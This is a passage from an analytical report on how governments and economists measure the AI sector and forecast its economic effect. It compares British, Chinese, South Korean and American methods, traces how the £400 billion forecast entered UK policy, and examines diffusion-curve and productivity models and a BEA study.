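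The study has revised some of its earlier figures. DSIT originally reported that investment in AI companies fell by 53% in 2023, which implies a total of about £1.1 billion. The 2024 edition gives a fall of about 40%, to £1.5 billion, presumably because the researchers had learned of more deals or companies. Investment of £2.9 billion in 2024 is 93% more than the revised figure but about 160% more than the original. The researchers also sharply raised their figure for registrations in 2023. But they kept the original headline totals for 2023, 3,713 companies and £14.2 billion, so the published growth rates compare new totals with unrevised ones.

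The 2024 edition also contains an error. One table gives 2,750 diversified companies, while the figures in another add up to 2,570. Only the smaller number fits the total of 5,862. Using the larger one would put the year's growth in diversified companies at 82% instead of 70%.

The government's newer statistics on digital and technologies companies will have the same problem when a second edition appears. DSIT calls its lists "dynamic" and warns that its definition of the sector may change between releases as it refreshes them. In the June 2026 release, the AI list uses 2024 data, the engineering biology list 2023 data and the semiconductor list 2025 data. Turnover could jump by billions of pounds simply because DSIT replaces the AI list with a newer one. The government advises readers not to use the first release to judge the sector's progress or to compare the sector directly with other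 countries.

### China

China's statisticians start from industries more than from companies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology divides the AI industry into four layers: foundation (computing power, algorithms and data), framework (the tools developers use to build models), model (large models and related products) and application (AI in particular industries). The "core" AI industry, for which the government has set output targets, leaves out most businesses that only apply AI.

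*Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, by Zhu, Geng and He, proposes a way to measure that core. One of the three works at the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics and the other two at a university in Zhejiang province. They merge frameworks, algorithms and models into one level, because developers can't easily separate them, and end up with four levels. For each level they name industries in China's official classification and count every company in them.

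| Level | Industries that count in full |
|---|---|
| Computing power services | Chip design and manufacture, computers, internet access, basic software, internet security |
| Data services | Data processing and storage, internet search, content for games and animation |
| Algorithm models | Support software, financial information services, five kinds of internet platform |
| Intelligent terminals | Wearable devices, drones, robots, smart devices for vehicles, 3D printers |

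The list has 29 industries, and many of their products have little to do with AI. A factory that makes ordinary office computers counts in full, and so does a company that runs a platform for everyday services such as food delivery. Under the UK's method, the factory would count only if it sold AI, and then only for the share of its staff who worked on AI.

For companies outside the 29 industries, Zhu and colleagues compiled a dictionary of 110 keywords and searched for them in each company's description of its main business or products. Government departments then confirm whether each candidate does AI work. Some keywords are specific, such as "machine translation" and "deep neural networks", but others, such as "blockchain", "database" and "cloud computing", would bring in many ordinary technology firms. The confirmation step should remove some of these, but it also gives a lot of influence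 to officials, who may prefer a large local AI industry to a small one.

The list of industries includes basic and support software but not application software. Slatecheck sells a finished program, so it would go through the keyword search, where "image recognition" would probably pick it up. An office computer factory would count without a search or confirmation. Of the six invented firms used earlier, the chip designer and the data centre would count automatically, while the model developer, the app company and the consultancy would depend on the search. The bank should be excluded because it sells no AI, but "smart banking" is a keyword, so a bank that described itself that way could become a candidate.

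Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a place they call Region A, which may be Zhejiang because they use that province's catalogue as their list of industries. They publish growth rates but no totals. In 2024 the number of companies rose by 14.7% and revenue by 11.6%, while total profit fell by 2.1%. Companies in computing power services made a loss, and profits from intelligent terminals fell by 8.4%.

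Those growth rates are far below Britain's 58% and 68% for the same year. Region A's AI companies may have grown more slowly, but the method probably contributes too. Region A already counts chip factories whether or not their owners mention AI, so rebranding can't add them to the total. The total also includes ordinary computers and games, which hold down its growth. Counting whole industries gives a total that is too large but fairly steady, while Britain's method gives a smaller total that changes more as companies adopt or drop the AI label.

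DSIT has tested how well industry codes can stand in for a list of companies, but for the whole digital and technologies sector, not AI alone. The 22 codes it chose as the best fit missed 21% of the companies on its list, and 61% of the companies they picked up were not on the list. The 61% exaggerates the mismatch, because DSIT listed a digital company only if it had a website, and many of the extra companies may be small software firms without one. But codes would probably fit AI worse, because it is a much smaller category than digital technology.

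### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT surveys the country's AI companies every year, and the survey has the status of an official national statistic. 최, 허 and 안 (2021) describe the survey and its limits in *A Proposal on National AI Industry Statistics System*. They were researchers at the country's Software Policy & Research Institute, and the ministry funded their work.

The survey covers businesses that have at least one person working in AI and that develop the technology or make, distribute or support products based on it. Consultants and brokers can qualify, and both hardware and software count. The ministry tries to survey every such business, not just a sample, and the 2019 round covered 424. The questionnaire asks about technology, sales, staff, investment and obstacles. Asking firms directly avoids much of the guesswork in the UK's staff rule, because a firm's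 accountant is better placed to know what it earns from AI than someone searching the web. Firms can still relabel their products, since each firm decides what to call AI.

A complete survey also misses any firm that isn't on its list. Britain's first study found 3,170 AI companies for 2022, more than seven times the Korean number for 2019. Some of that gap must be a real difference between the countries, and some must reflect three years of growth. But British researchers searched the web for any company that described itself in the right words, while a questionnaire reaches only companies that someone has already identified. Without a Korean count by the British method, or a British count by the Korean method, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

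최 and colleagues were more worried that the ministry's survey covers suppliers and leaves out companies that only use AI. About 80% of the AI statistics they reviewed from the United States, Canada, Europe, China and Japan dealt with the use of AI or attitudes to it. In South Korea, the supplier survey was the only one devoted to AI. They found questions that touched on AI in ten of 23 other official surveys, but considered two of those barely relevant. Most of the other eight covered little more than whether a firm used, or worked on, AI and other new technologies.

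They therefore proposed keeping the supplier survey, with extra questions on exports and on bringing products to market, and adding a separate survey of users. The new survey would cover companies in any industry that use AI in their business, whether they built it or bought it, and companies that had committed staff or money to AI but were not yet using it. It would include, for example, a bank with 300 people building fraud-detection models, which the existing survey leaves out. The questions would cover the kinds of AI in use, how firms obtained it, what they did with it and what obstacles they met.

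A survey that only includes users can't produce a use rate, because it leaves out the non-users. South Korea could take the rate from an existing survey of computer use in businesses of all kinds, which already covers whether each one uses AI, whether it plans to, and why not. It makes sense to keep the two surveys separate, as long as nobody adds their results together, because a software company may both sell AI and use it, and so be counted in both.

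The review by 최 and colleagues also shows that international comparisons are easiest to trust within the EU, where the European Commission had put the same questions about AI to companies in all 27 countries. Managers in Finland and Greece may still understand "AI" differently, but using one questionnaire removes most of the differences that make sector totals so hard to compare.

### Four counts side by side

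The United States has no official total yet, so the last column uses Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, which counts computing instead of companies.

| | Britain, 2024 study by the UK government | China, method of Zhu and colleagues | South Korea, ministry survey in 최 and colleagues | United States, Korinek and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Contractors working for a ministry | Researchers, one of them at the statistics bureau's institute | A ministry | Two economists |
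| Unit | Companies | Companies, most of them by industry | Businesses with at least one person working in AI | Hours of AI computing |
| Whole firm or share | Whole if dedicated, estimated share if diversified | Whole in the 29 industries | Firms report for themselves | Neither |
| Chips, data centres and devices | In, if the firm sells them as AI | All in, including ordinary computers | AI hardware in | Computing in data centres only |
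| Measure | Revenue and GVA | Revenue and profit | Sales | Value added, without wages |
| Latest result | 5,862 companies, £23.9bn revenue, £11.8bn GVA (2024) | Companies up 14.7%, revenue up 11.6% (one region, 2024) | 424 businesses (2019 round) | About $250bn (2025) |

Each column measures something different, and the years differ too. If measured revenue grows by 50% a year, comparing one country's 2024 figure with another's 2023 figure overstates the relative size of the first country's sector by 50%, even if both countries define the sector the same way.

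Britain and China would be the hardest pair to compare, because a fair comparison would need either a Chinese total without the ordinary computers, games and platforms, or a British total that included them. Zhu and colleagues publish neither a Chinese total nor its parts. Britain's own figures give an idea of how large the error could be. If a Chinese total that counted whole industries were ten times Britain's £23.9 billion of AI revenue, it would be about equal to the £237 billion that the June 2026 statistics give for whole companies in six technologies. The second comparison would be wrong too, because the £237 billion includes quantum and biotechnology companies and leaves out most makers of ordinary computers.

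### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States are easier to compare, because both estimates include a version of value added for 2023. Korinek and McKelvey put American "AI GDP" at $42 billion that year. The UK study put the British AI sector's GVA at £5.8 billion, or about $7.2 billion at that year's average exchange rate of roughly $1.24 to the pound. By these figures, the American AI sector was about six times as large as the British one.

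But the American figure covers computing for training and running models, while the British one also includes consultancies, app companies and thousands of firms that rent a model. The closest British equivalent is the 25 strategic infrastructure providers, which build models or run the computers behind them. DSIT attributed 42% of the sector's GVA, or about £2.4 billion, to this group. Using that amount instead of the sector total more than doubles the ratio of the American figure to the British one.

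Korinek and McKelvey also leave out wages, which GVA includes. Adding wages raises the American total for 2025 by a little over 4%, and applying the same percentage to 2023 moves the ratio slightly further.

| Comparison for 2023 | United States | Britain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | $42bn | $7.2bn | 5.8 |
| Britain limited to the 25 strategic providers | $42bn | $3.0bn | 13.9 |
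| The same, with wages added to the American figure | $44bn | $3.0bn | 14.5 |

The two estimates are still only loosely comparable. The British estimate depends on counting AI staff in Britain, so a Google engineer in London adds to it even if the model they work on runs on computers in Iowa. The American estimate includes computing that serves British customers. Either difference could change the ratio again.

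The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. Based on the published totals, AI made up a larger share of the British economy than of the American one in 2023, but with more similar definitions it made up a much smaller share. The same two studies could therefore support a claim that either country was ahead.

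## How the numbers affect policy

Ministers use figures about AI to argue for programmes, set targets and report progress. The best-documented British example is a forecast that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, which the government and its agencies repeated from January 2025.

### The £400 billion forecast

The figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report by the consultancy Public First that Google commissioned. Most of the report covers what Google's products, such as search and maps, contribute to Britain, but it also estimates that generative AI could create "over £400 billion in value" by 2030, equivalent to growth of 2.6% a year. Google's blog post about the report, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), added the words "under the right conditions". According to Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn*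 (2023), the estimate left out the impact on some jobs and businesses.

Public First took an American database of 17,000 work tasks in about 800 occupations and used a language model to rate how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. From these ratings, the consultants estimated how much of each occupation AI could automate, then converted the results to British occupations. They assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. A 2023 forecast for 2030 covers only seven years, so the result depends heavily on the share of the effect that arrives early, which the published method doesn't include.

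The report also lists policies that Google wanted from the government, including a national skills service, more public research funding and a publicly accessible research cloud. Public First states that Google supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates. But Google sells AI, so it had an interest in publicising a large forecast.

The £400 billion figure entered government policy through the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025. Enterprise Nation's *Government announces plan to turbocharge artificial intelligence* reported that the plan cited Google research for the figure, and that the government accepted all 50 of the plan's recommendations.

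The figure changed as other people repeated it. The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), about AI skills, named the Public First report but changed "over £400 billion" to "up to £400 billion", turning a minimum into a maximum. National Technology News' *New government measures address 'major AI skills gap'* then described the figure as something the government had "previously estimated", although it was a company's forecast.

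On 28 January 2026, DSIT published a much lower estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion. The same day, a Skills England blog post, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), cited AI's "potential to add £400 billion". Ministers had the lower estimate by November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation.

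The government explained the difference only when an opposition politician asked. In October 2026, Spencer asked what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. Narayan replied that it came from the report commissioned by Google, then gave the newer range. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that the answer did not withdraw the old figure.

### The government's own range

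DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme, describes the model behind the new range in enough detail to reproduce it. The model starts from an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.39 and 1.27 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade, depending mainly on how fast businesses adopt it. It assumes that AI use starts at 5% in 2024 and grows by a constant percentage each year, and that each year's gain is proportional to use.

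In the medium case, productivity is 10.1% higher by 2034, when 47% of businesses use AI. In 2030, 19.2% of businesses use it, which is about 41% of the 2034 level. The productivity gain in 2030 is therefore 41% of 10.1%, or 4.1%. DSIT applies that to a forecast GVA of £2,840 billion and gets £117 billion, which Narayan rounded to £120 billion. The explainer works through only this case, but the same steps reproduce both ends of the range.

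| Scenario | AI use in 2030 | AI use in 2034 | Productivity gain by 2034 | Productivity gain in 2030 | Extra GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14.7% | 30% | 4.0% | 1.9% | £55bn |
| Medium | 19.2% | 47% | 10.1% | 4.1% | £117bn |
| Rapid | 22.2% | 60% | 13.5% | 5.0% | £141bn |

The formula is flawed because it includes a gain of about 1.1%, or £28 billion, from the 5% AI use already reached in 2024, although the OECD estimate is about future growth. If DSIT counted only the increase in use after 2024, its central estimate would fall from £117 billion to about £97 billion.

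Public First's older forecast of £400 billion and DSIT's newer medium case both seem to describe a yearly gain, but Public First's figure is more than three times DSIT's. Growth of 2.6% a year for six or seven years would make an economy the size of Britain's larger by roughly £400 billion to £500 billion every year, which suggests that Public First meant a yearly amount. Its later report, *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, confirms this by referring to "annual economic growth". The two forecasts would roughly match if the £400 billion were a running total, because the gains in DSIT's medium case for every year from 2025 to 2030 add up to about £420 billion.

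The methodology for *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, by BCG, another consultancy, puts the cumulative gain at £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. A reader who sees both figures could easily think that BCG had confirmed Public First's estimate, but the low end of BCG's range averages only £40 billion a year.

It is hard to find a decision that depended on the £400 billion forecast. Clifford's main argument was that underinvesting in AI was riskier than overinvesting, which doesn't require a precise forecast. The government also kept its policies when the estimate fell. In June 2025 it promised to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030. It still had that target in June 2026, when DSIT's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) used the lower range and announced more than £200 million for AI adoption. The forecast probably did more to win support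 for the policy than to shape it. It could still have done harm if, for example, the Treasury had used it to choose between funding AI and funding railways.

DSIT estimates the benefit of the training programme at more than £7.5 billion a year. It assumes that training raises GVA by 1% for 10 million workers, whose average GVA is about £77,000. If the real effect were 0.1%, the benefit would be less than £0.8 billion a year. DSIT calls the estimate highly uncertain and plans to measure the returns more accurately.

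### "150 times faster"

In the foreword to the 2024 sector study, the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the AI sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies*. By June 2026, the foreword on the government's website no longer contained this claim, though it still included the 85% growth in the number of companies.

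The claim doesn't specify which kind of growth it compares, but it is possible to work backwards from the published totals.

| Measure of the AI sector | Growth, 2022 to 2024 | Growth in the economy that would make the ratio 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 72% | 0.5% |
| Companies | 85% | 0.6% |
| Revenue | 125% | 0.8% |
| GVA | 219% | 1.5% |

British GDP grew by about 1.5% after inflation in those two years, so the claim almost certainly compares the sector's GVA, which is not adjusted for inflation, with inflation-adjusted GDP. Prices across the economy rose by roughly 10%, so GDP grew by about 12% in cash terms, and the AI sector grew about 19 times as fast rather than 150 times. Adjusting both figures for inflation gives about 127 times.

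The two fair comparisons differ so much because the economy's real growth was close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large ratio. If GDP had grown by 0.5%, the same AI sector would have grown more than 400 times as fast. If GDP had shrunk, the ratio would have been negative.

Much of the sector's growth also came from changes to the list of companies. Revenue at the companies on the 2022 list probably rose by 45% to 58%, which is still very fast but only four or five times the economy's growth in cash terms. The sector's share of all growth would have been a more useful figure for a foreword. Its GVA rose by £8.1 billion, while the whole economy's rose by about £270 billion in cash terms, so AI companies accounted for about 3% of the increase, even including the growth from changes to the list.

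### Policies that change the measure

AI policy can also change what researchers count. Clifford recommended AI Growth Zones, areas where the government would speed up planning permission and power supplies for data centres. The UK government then added data centres to the taxonomy in the 2024 sector study, citing support for the zones as a reason. This is one of the few documented links between a policy and a measure.

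Counting data centres in the AI sector makes sense, because a government that wants more of them should know how many it has. But it also makes the sector total a poor test of the policy. If a Growth Zone attracts a data centre with £200 million of yearly revenue, the AI sector grows by £200 million, though under the old taxonomy it might not have grown at all. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing the total with and without data centres.

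The investment figures are also hard to interpret. In June 2025 the minister Lord Vallance credited a group of data centre policies, including the zones, with £45 billion of private investment announced since July 2024. Clifford didn't propose the zones until January 2025, so they can't have prompted the earlier announcements, and some companies would have built in Britain anyway.

Targets give officials a stronger reason to count generously. China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017, with targets for the size of the "core" AI industry and of related industries:

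| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets for related industries are about ten times as large as those for the core AI industry, and it is much less clear which companies belong in them. A carmaker that uses AI to inspect paintwork could count as related, and so could the company that sells it the cameras. An official who needs another 10 billion yuan to meet a target could reach it more easily by counting the carmaker than by helping AI companies grow.

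Officials have an incentive to inflate the Chinese totals, and it is plausible but not established that they have done so. The method that Zhu and colleagues proposed would give them the opportunity, because they would decide the borderline cases. But its trial found fairly slow growth and falling profits, which are not the results an official trying to impress Beijing would choose.

Britain's training target shows a milder version of the problem. The government promised to train 10 million workers, but DSIT's explainer reports progress as the number of courses completed, which had reached 1,001,147 by January 2026. One employee who takes an introductory course, a course on writing prompts and a course on data protection could count three times. The total also includes training that partner companies such as Google and Microsoft gave their own staff.

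The government also wants Britain to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The easiest way to raise the use rate would be to persuade small firms to buy chatbot subscriptions, but DSIT acknowledges in its interim response that the real gains come from redesigning how a business works.

### Producers, regions and foreign suppliers

Sector totals could lead a government to favour companies that sell AI over companies that use it. Suppose £1 million of public money could either help Slatecheck add £500,000 to its yearly GVA or help insurers save £2 million a year by using AI. The sector study would count only the Slatecheck gain as growth. The foreword to the 2024 study calls the study "critical to monitoring the implementation of the Action Plan", although a third of the plan is about adoption and the study leaves out adopters.

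British spending doesn't show much sign of this bias. DSIT argues in its interim response that most of the benefits of earlier waves of technology went to the companies that adopted it best, and most of the schemes it describes are for adopters. One of them, a £100 million fund, pays for businesses to test AI tools from British suppliers, so it also helps producers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also combines support for AI across the country with support for home-grown AI firms. Some government language does favour producers, such as Clifford's call for Britain to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", but Clifford justified this goal by influence over the technology and a share of its profits, not by the sector totals.

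Counts of companies could also reward places with many small firms. A town with 40 three-person start-ups has 40 times as many AI companies as a town with one 400-person laboratory. The 2024 study reports that the number of AI companies has at least doubled since 2022 in the West Midlands, the North West, Wales and some other areas, but a doubling means little where there were few companies to begin with. The counts also locate companies by their registered offices, and a small company often registers at its accountant's address.

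No regional decision seems to have depended on these counts so far. Clifford wanted Growth Zones in places with spare land and power, such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which is almost the opposite of choosing places where AI companies already are. Future decisions could depend on the counts more directly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) proposes a frequently updated classification of industries to guide industrial strategy, skills policy and regional growth programmes. If a ministry used such a classification to allocate money, a company could bring funding to its town by rewriting its website.

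Sector totals are especially poor at showing how much British companies depend on foreign suppliers. Suppose Slatecheck's competitor, which rents its image model from an American company, has £1 million in sales and pays £400,000 for the model. It adds £1 million to the sector's revenue and, if it buys nothing else, £600,000 to the sector's GVA. If the American company doubled its price, the competitor's GVA would fall to £200,000, but its revenue would stay the same. The total for 2024 doesn't show how many of the 5,862 companies depend on a foreign supplier in this way.

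The warnings about dependence have come from evidence other than the totals. Some companies interviewed for the 2024 study worried about relying on foreign cloud services and language models, and one interviewee said that "most of our data is stored with AWS or Google". *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reported a similar warning about a handful of foreign companies. Clifford's plan had already called for computing capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, so the government did not need the totals to notice the problem.

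The totals might make it harder to judge whether British companies are becoming less dependent on American suppliers. Clifford classes all privately owned data centres in Britain as "domestic" computing, including foreign-owned ones. A new American-owned data centre in a Growth Zone would therefore raise the totals for both domestic computing and the AI sector, even if British companies depended on American suppliers as much as before.

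### The case for publishing uncertain estimates

The researchers could reasonably reply that most of these problems come from how other people use their figures, and that the alternatives are worse. An estimate based on industry codes would probably be less accurate, since the codes DSIT tested matched the digital and technologies sector poorly. Gallagher (2026), the government's AI Champion for that sector, says in *AI Adoption Plan* that identifying individual companies "substantially improves" on industry codes.

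The official documents also describe their limits fairly openly. The 2024 study describes its methods as experimental, and DSIT's explainer calls its range highly uncertain. The government's digital and technologies statistics come with warnings against particular uses, such as estimating the size of a single technology.

Few people who hear a number see the warnings that came with it. Within two years, the £400 billion figure was being quoted without the phrase "under the right conditions", and the claim that AI had grown 150 times faster appeared in the foreword to the same study that called its methods experimental. Officials also had other numbers to choose from. In a ministerial answer of October 2024, the government valued the AI sector at £72.3 billion, about three times the revenue that its own study later found for that year.

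Withholding uncertain estimates would probably make this worse. The Tony Blair Institute argues that when people lose trust in official statistics, misleading or politically loaded numbers can replace them. Something similar happened with the £400 billion figure, because the government doesn't seem to have published its own model until January 2026. A thematic account from the ONS would give ministers a better figure for the AI sector, but it would not forecast what AI adoption could add to the economy.

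DSIT's forecast has weaknesses too, but outsiders can find them because DSIT published its formulas. They can see that the model includes £28 billion from AI in 2024 and recalculate the forecast without that amount. They can't do this for the £400 billion, because Public First's published method leaves out how much of the effect it expected by 2030.

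## How measurement error affects forecasts of AI's spread

Every forecast of AI's economic effect must assume how much of that effect will arrive by a given year. Public First left this step out of its published method. Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve, because new products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new customers. They fit the curve to past use rates, so a small error in those rates can become a large error in the forecast.

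### The diffusion curve

The standard version is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of businesses that use AI in year t. The ceiling, K, is the share that will eventually use it. The midpoint, t0, is the year when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The speed, r, is roughly the yearly growth rate while use is low. Use takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, so a speed of 0.25 means about 18 years.

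Suppose a survey finds that 9% of businesses used AI last year and 10% use it this year, that every business will eventually use it, and that the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. That ratio rose from 9/91 (0.099) to 10/90 (0.111), an increase of 12%. At that rate, it will reach 1 in about 19 years, when half of businesses will use AI.

Suppose the statisticians reworded the question this year, and the survey finds that 17% of businesses use AI instead of 10%. The ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't is then 17 to 83 (0.205), about double last year's. If the ratio keeps doubling every year, half of all businesses will use AI in about two years, even though the new wording didn't change how they work. The U.S. Census Bureau's new wording in November 2025 caused a jump of about this size.

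A careful forecaster would restate last year's figure. If the new question finds 1.7 times as many users as the old one, last year's 9% becomes 15.3%, and the curve reaches 50% in about 13 years. That still differs from 19 years because the new question covers a broader kind of use, which will reach half of all businesses sooner.

Ordinary sampling error also has a large effect. If each reading is off by only 0.3 percentage points, the true figures could be 9.3% and 9.7%, in which case use would reach 50% in about 48 years, or 8.7% and 10.3%, in which case it would take about 12 years.

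### The unknown ceiling

The 19-year forecast assumes that every business will eventually use AI. Two readings aren't enough to test this assumption, because the formula has three unknowns and any ceiling above 10% fits both readings exactly. The table shows what three ceilings imply for a country where use has just risen from 9% to 10%.

| Assumed ceiling | Use in 5 years | Use in 10 years | Use in 30 years |
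|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 53.7% |
| 100% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 78.5% |

The ceiling hardly matters for a five-year forecast, but it determines almost everything about a thirty-year one.

In theory, a third survey would show which ceiling is right. Next year's use would be 11.00% with a ceiling of 20%, 11.09% with a ceiling of 60% and 11.10% with a ceiling of 100%. No business survey is accurate enough to distinguish these figures, and the Census Bureau's rate often moves by several tenths of a point between panels. The ceiling becomes clear only when growth starts to slow, and by then most of the spread has happened.

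*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted 35,000 of these curves to simulated data to see how the uncertainty depends on how much of the curve the data cover. It also warns that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends trying several fits and preferring the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives the most weight to recent data. This could make forecasts from AI surveys worse, because the recent data often include the change of wording.

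Some technologies have an obvious ceiling on adoption. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the total number of cars. AI has no obvious ceiling because the limit depends on how use is defined. Nearly every business might one day use a chatbot occasionally, but far fewer might hand over most of their office work.

Estimates of the speed also vary with the data. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted one curve to nine years of McKinsey's company survey and got a speed of 0.25, then fitted another to AI's share of American job advertisements and got 0.13. At the first speed, AI takes about 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and at the second about 34. For AI agents in the fastest region, the paper assumes 0.85, or about five years. Its reason for the higher speed is that the McKinsey survey covers all kinds of machine learning and agents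 are newer, but the five-year forecast still rests mostly on judgement.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) are more open about this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. They assume that AI will have spread to 20%, 40% or 60% of the work it could help with by 2030, then calculate the speed needed to get there. Errors in today's figure therefore change the path but not the 2030 result. The drawback is that the data don't show which of the three scenarios is most likely, and the paper gives no probabilities.

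### Share times saving

Many forecasters turn the spread of AI into economic growth with a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024:

Productivity gain ≈ share of economic activity affected by AI × average cost saving there

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. If AI affects work that makes up 10% of GDP and cuts its cost by 30%, the economy can produce the same output with 3% less labour and capital, so productivity rises by about 3%. If the true share is 5%, the gain is 1.5%. The estimated gain is the share multiplied by the saving, so an error in either one changes it in proportion, and errors in both compound. If both are 50% too high, the estimated gain is 125% too high.

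Forecasters split the share into smaller parts and have to estimate each one. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs of three forecasts. The table shows these inputs, using only the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

| | Acemoglu, 2024 | Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Korinek and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 30% |
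| Part of that work where businesses use it | 23% | 50% | 40% |
| Average gain there | 27% | 40% | 45% (in logarithms) |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 3.1% in six years |

Acemoglu meant his result as a ceiling, but Aghion and Bunel's is about ten times as high. Most of the difference comes from the share of work, which is the product of the first two rows. That share is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel, a factor of 6.5, while their savings differ by a factor of 1.5.

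Forecasters who start from the same data can get very different estimates of how much work AI could affect. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) both used a classification of work tasks by Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu counted tasks and got 20%. The Penn Wharton researchers counted jobs in which AI could automate at least half of the activities, and got 42%. They then assumed that only part of this would happen. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), they put the share of GDP affected at 10% in the short run and 15% after two decades, with savings rising from 25% to 40%.

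*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has the highest of these ten-year estimates, at 19.9%. The paper keeps Acemoglu's share of tasks but replaces the 27% saving with a 175% rise in productivity, projected from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers. By leaving out the 23% in Acemoglu's second row, it also assumes that businesses would use AI wherever it could help. Putting the 23% back would cut the result to 4.6%. A 175% rise in productivity means that a task takes 36% of the time it used to, which is a saving of 64%, not 175%. Using 64%, with the 23% included, gives a gain of 1.7%.

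The OECD estimates behind the UK government's 2030 range also depend on how fast businesses adopt AI. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) notes that the most optimistic scenario assumes AI will spread as fast as mobile phones did. A forecaster who assumed slower adoption, based on a different precedent, would predict a smaller gain from the same technology.

Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as a forecast from 2024. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them in production. The cost savings assumed in the 2024 forecast may therefore already be too low, but the evidence on the share of tasks affected is less clear.

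A forecaster who put current use rates straight into the formula could overestimate AI's productivity gain. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of work and that businesses use it for 10% of that, with a gain of 35% in their middle scenario. These figures imply a productivity gain of about 0.3% so far. They started from the Census Bureau's rates (18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employees) and chose a lower figure because a firm that uses AI uses it for only some of its work. Using 18% instead would give a gain of 0.5%, and 32% would give 0.9%.

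### What the BEA study found

If AI has already raised productivity, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that use AI most. BEA economists Highfill and Samuels tested this in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (February 2026). They ranked 19 parts of the private economy by the share of firms that reported any use of AI in Census surveys, even if the firms had only tried it out. Information, professional services, real estate, company management and education made up the top quarter in 2022, which they called "AI-intensive". They then compared productivity growth in these industries with growth in the rest, before and after the end of 2021.

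They found that productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than expected in 2022 and 2023. The result was statistically strong. Output per worker or hour also grew faster, though the evidence for that was weaker. The industries also used less labour.

Highfill and Samuels instead ranked the industries by their AI use in 2018, to focus on early adopters. The estimated effect on productivity fell to 0.9 points, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The only change in the top group was that finance and insurance replaced education. A result that depends so heavily on one industry is weak evidence that AI raised productivity. The estimate that AI-intensive industries used less labour was more robust.

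Productivity growth in the AI-intensive industries rose from 0.7% to 2.0% a year, while in the others it fell from 0.5% to −0.4%. About two fifths of the 2-point effect comes from slower growth in the other industries. The method assumes that everything except AI affected both groups equally. That seems doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when restaurants, airlines and factories were recovering from the pandemic in a way that software companies were not.

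The effect is also large given that only 5.2% of firms across the economy reported using AI in 2022. If firms using AI produced a fifth of an industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow 10 percentage points faster each year to raise the industry's growth by 2 points. The survey probably missed some users, since 24.6% of firms answered that they didn't know whether they used AI, up from 6.7% in 2018. Highfill and Samuels counted all of these firms as non-users.

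Highfill and Samuels also could not separate firms that use AI from firms that make it, because the information industry includes both. A boom in software sales could therefore look like a benefit from using AI. They call their findings preliminary.

### Why the producing sector is a poor guide to use

The revenue growth of companies that sell AI is an unreliable basis for forecasting its spread, because revenue depends on price as well as on the number of customers. If AI became 90% cheaper and businesses used five times as much of it, revenue would halve. Revenue can also rise because a few customers use far more AI, because exports grow, or because existing sales are relabelled as AI.

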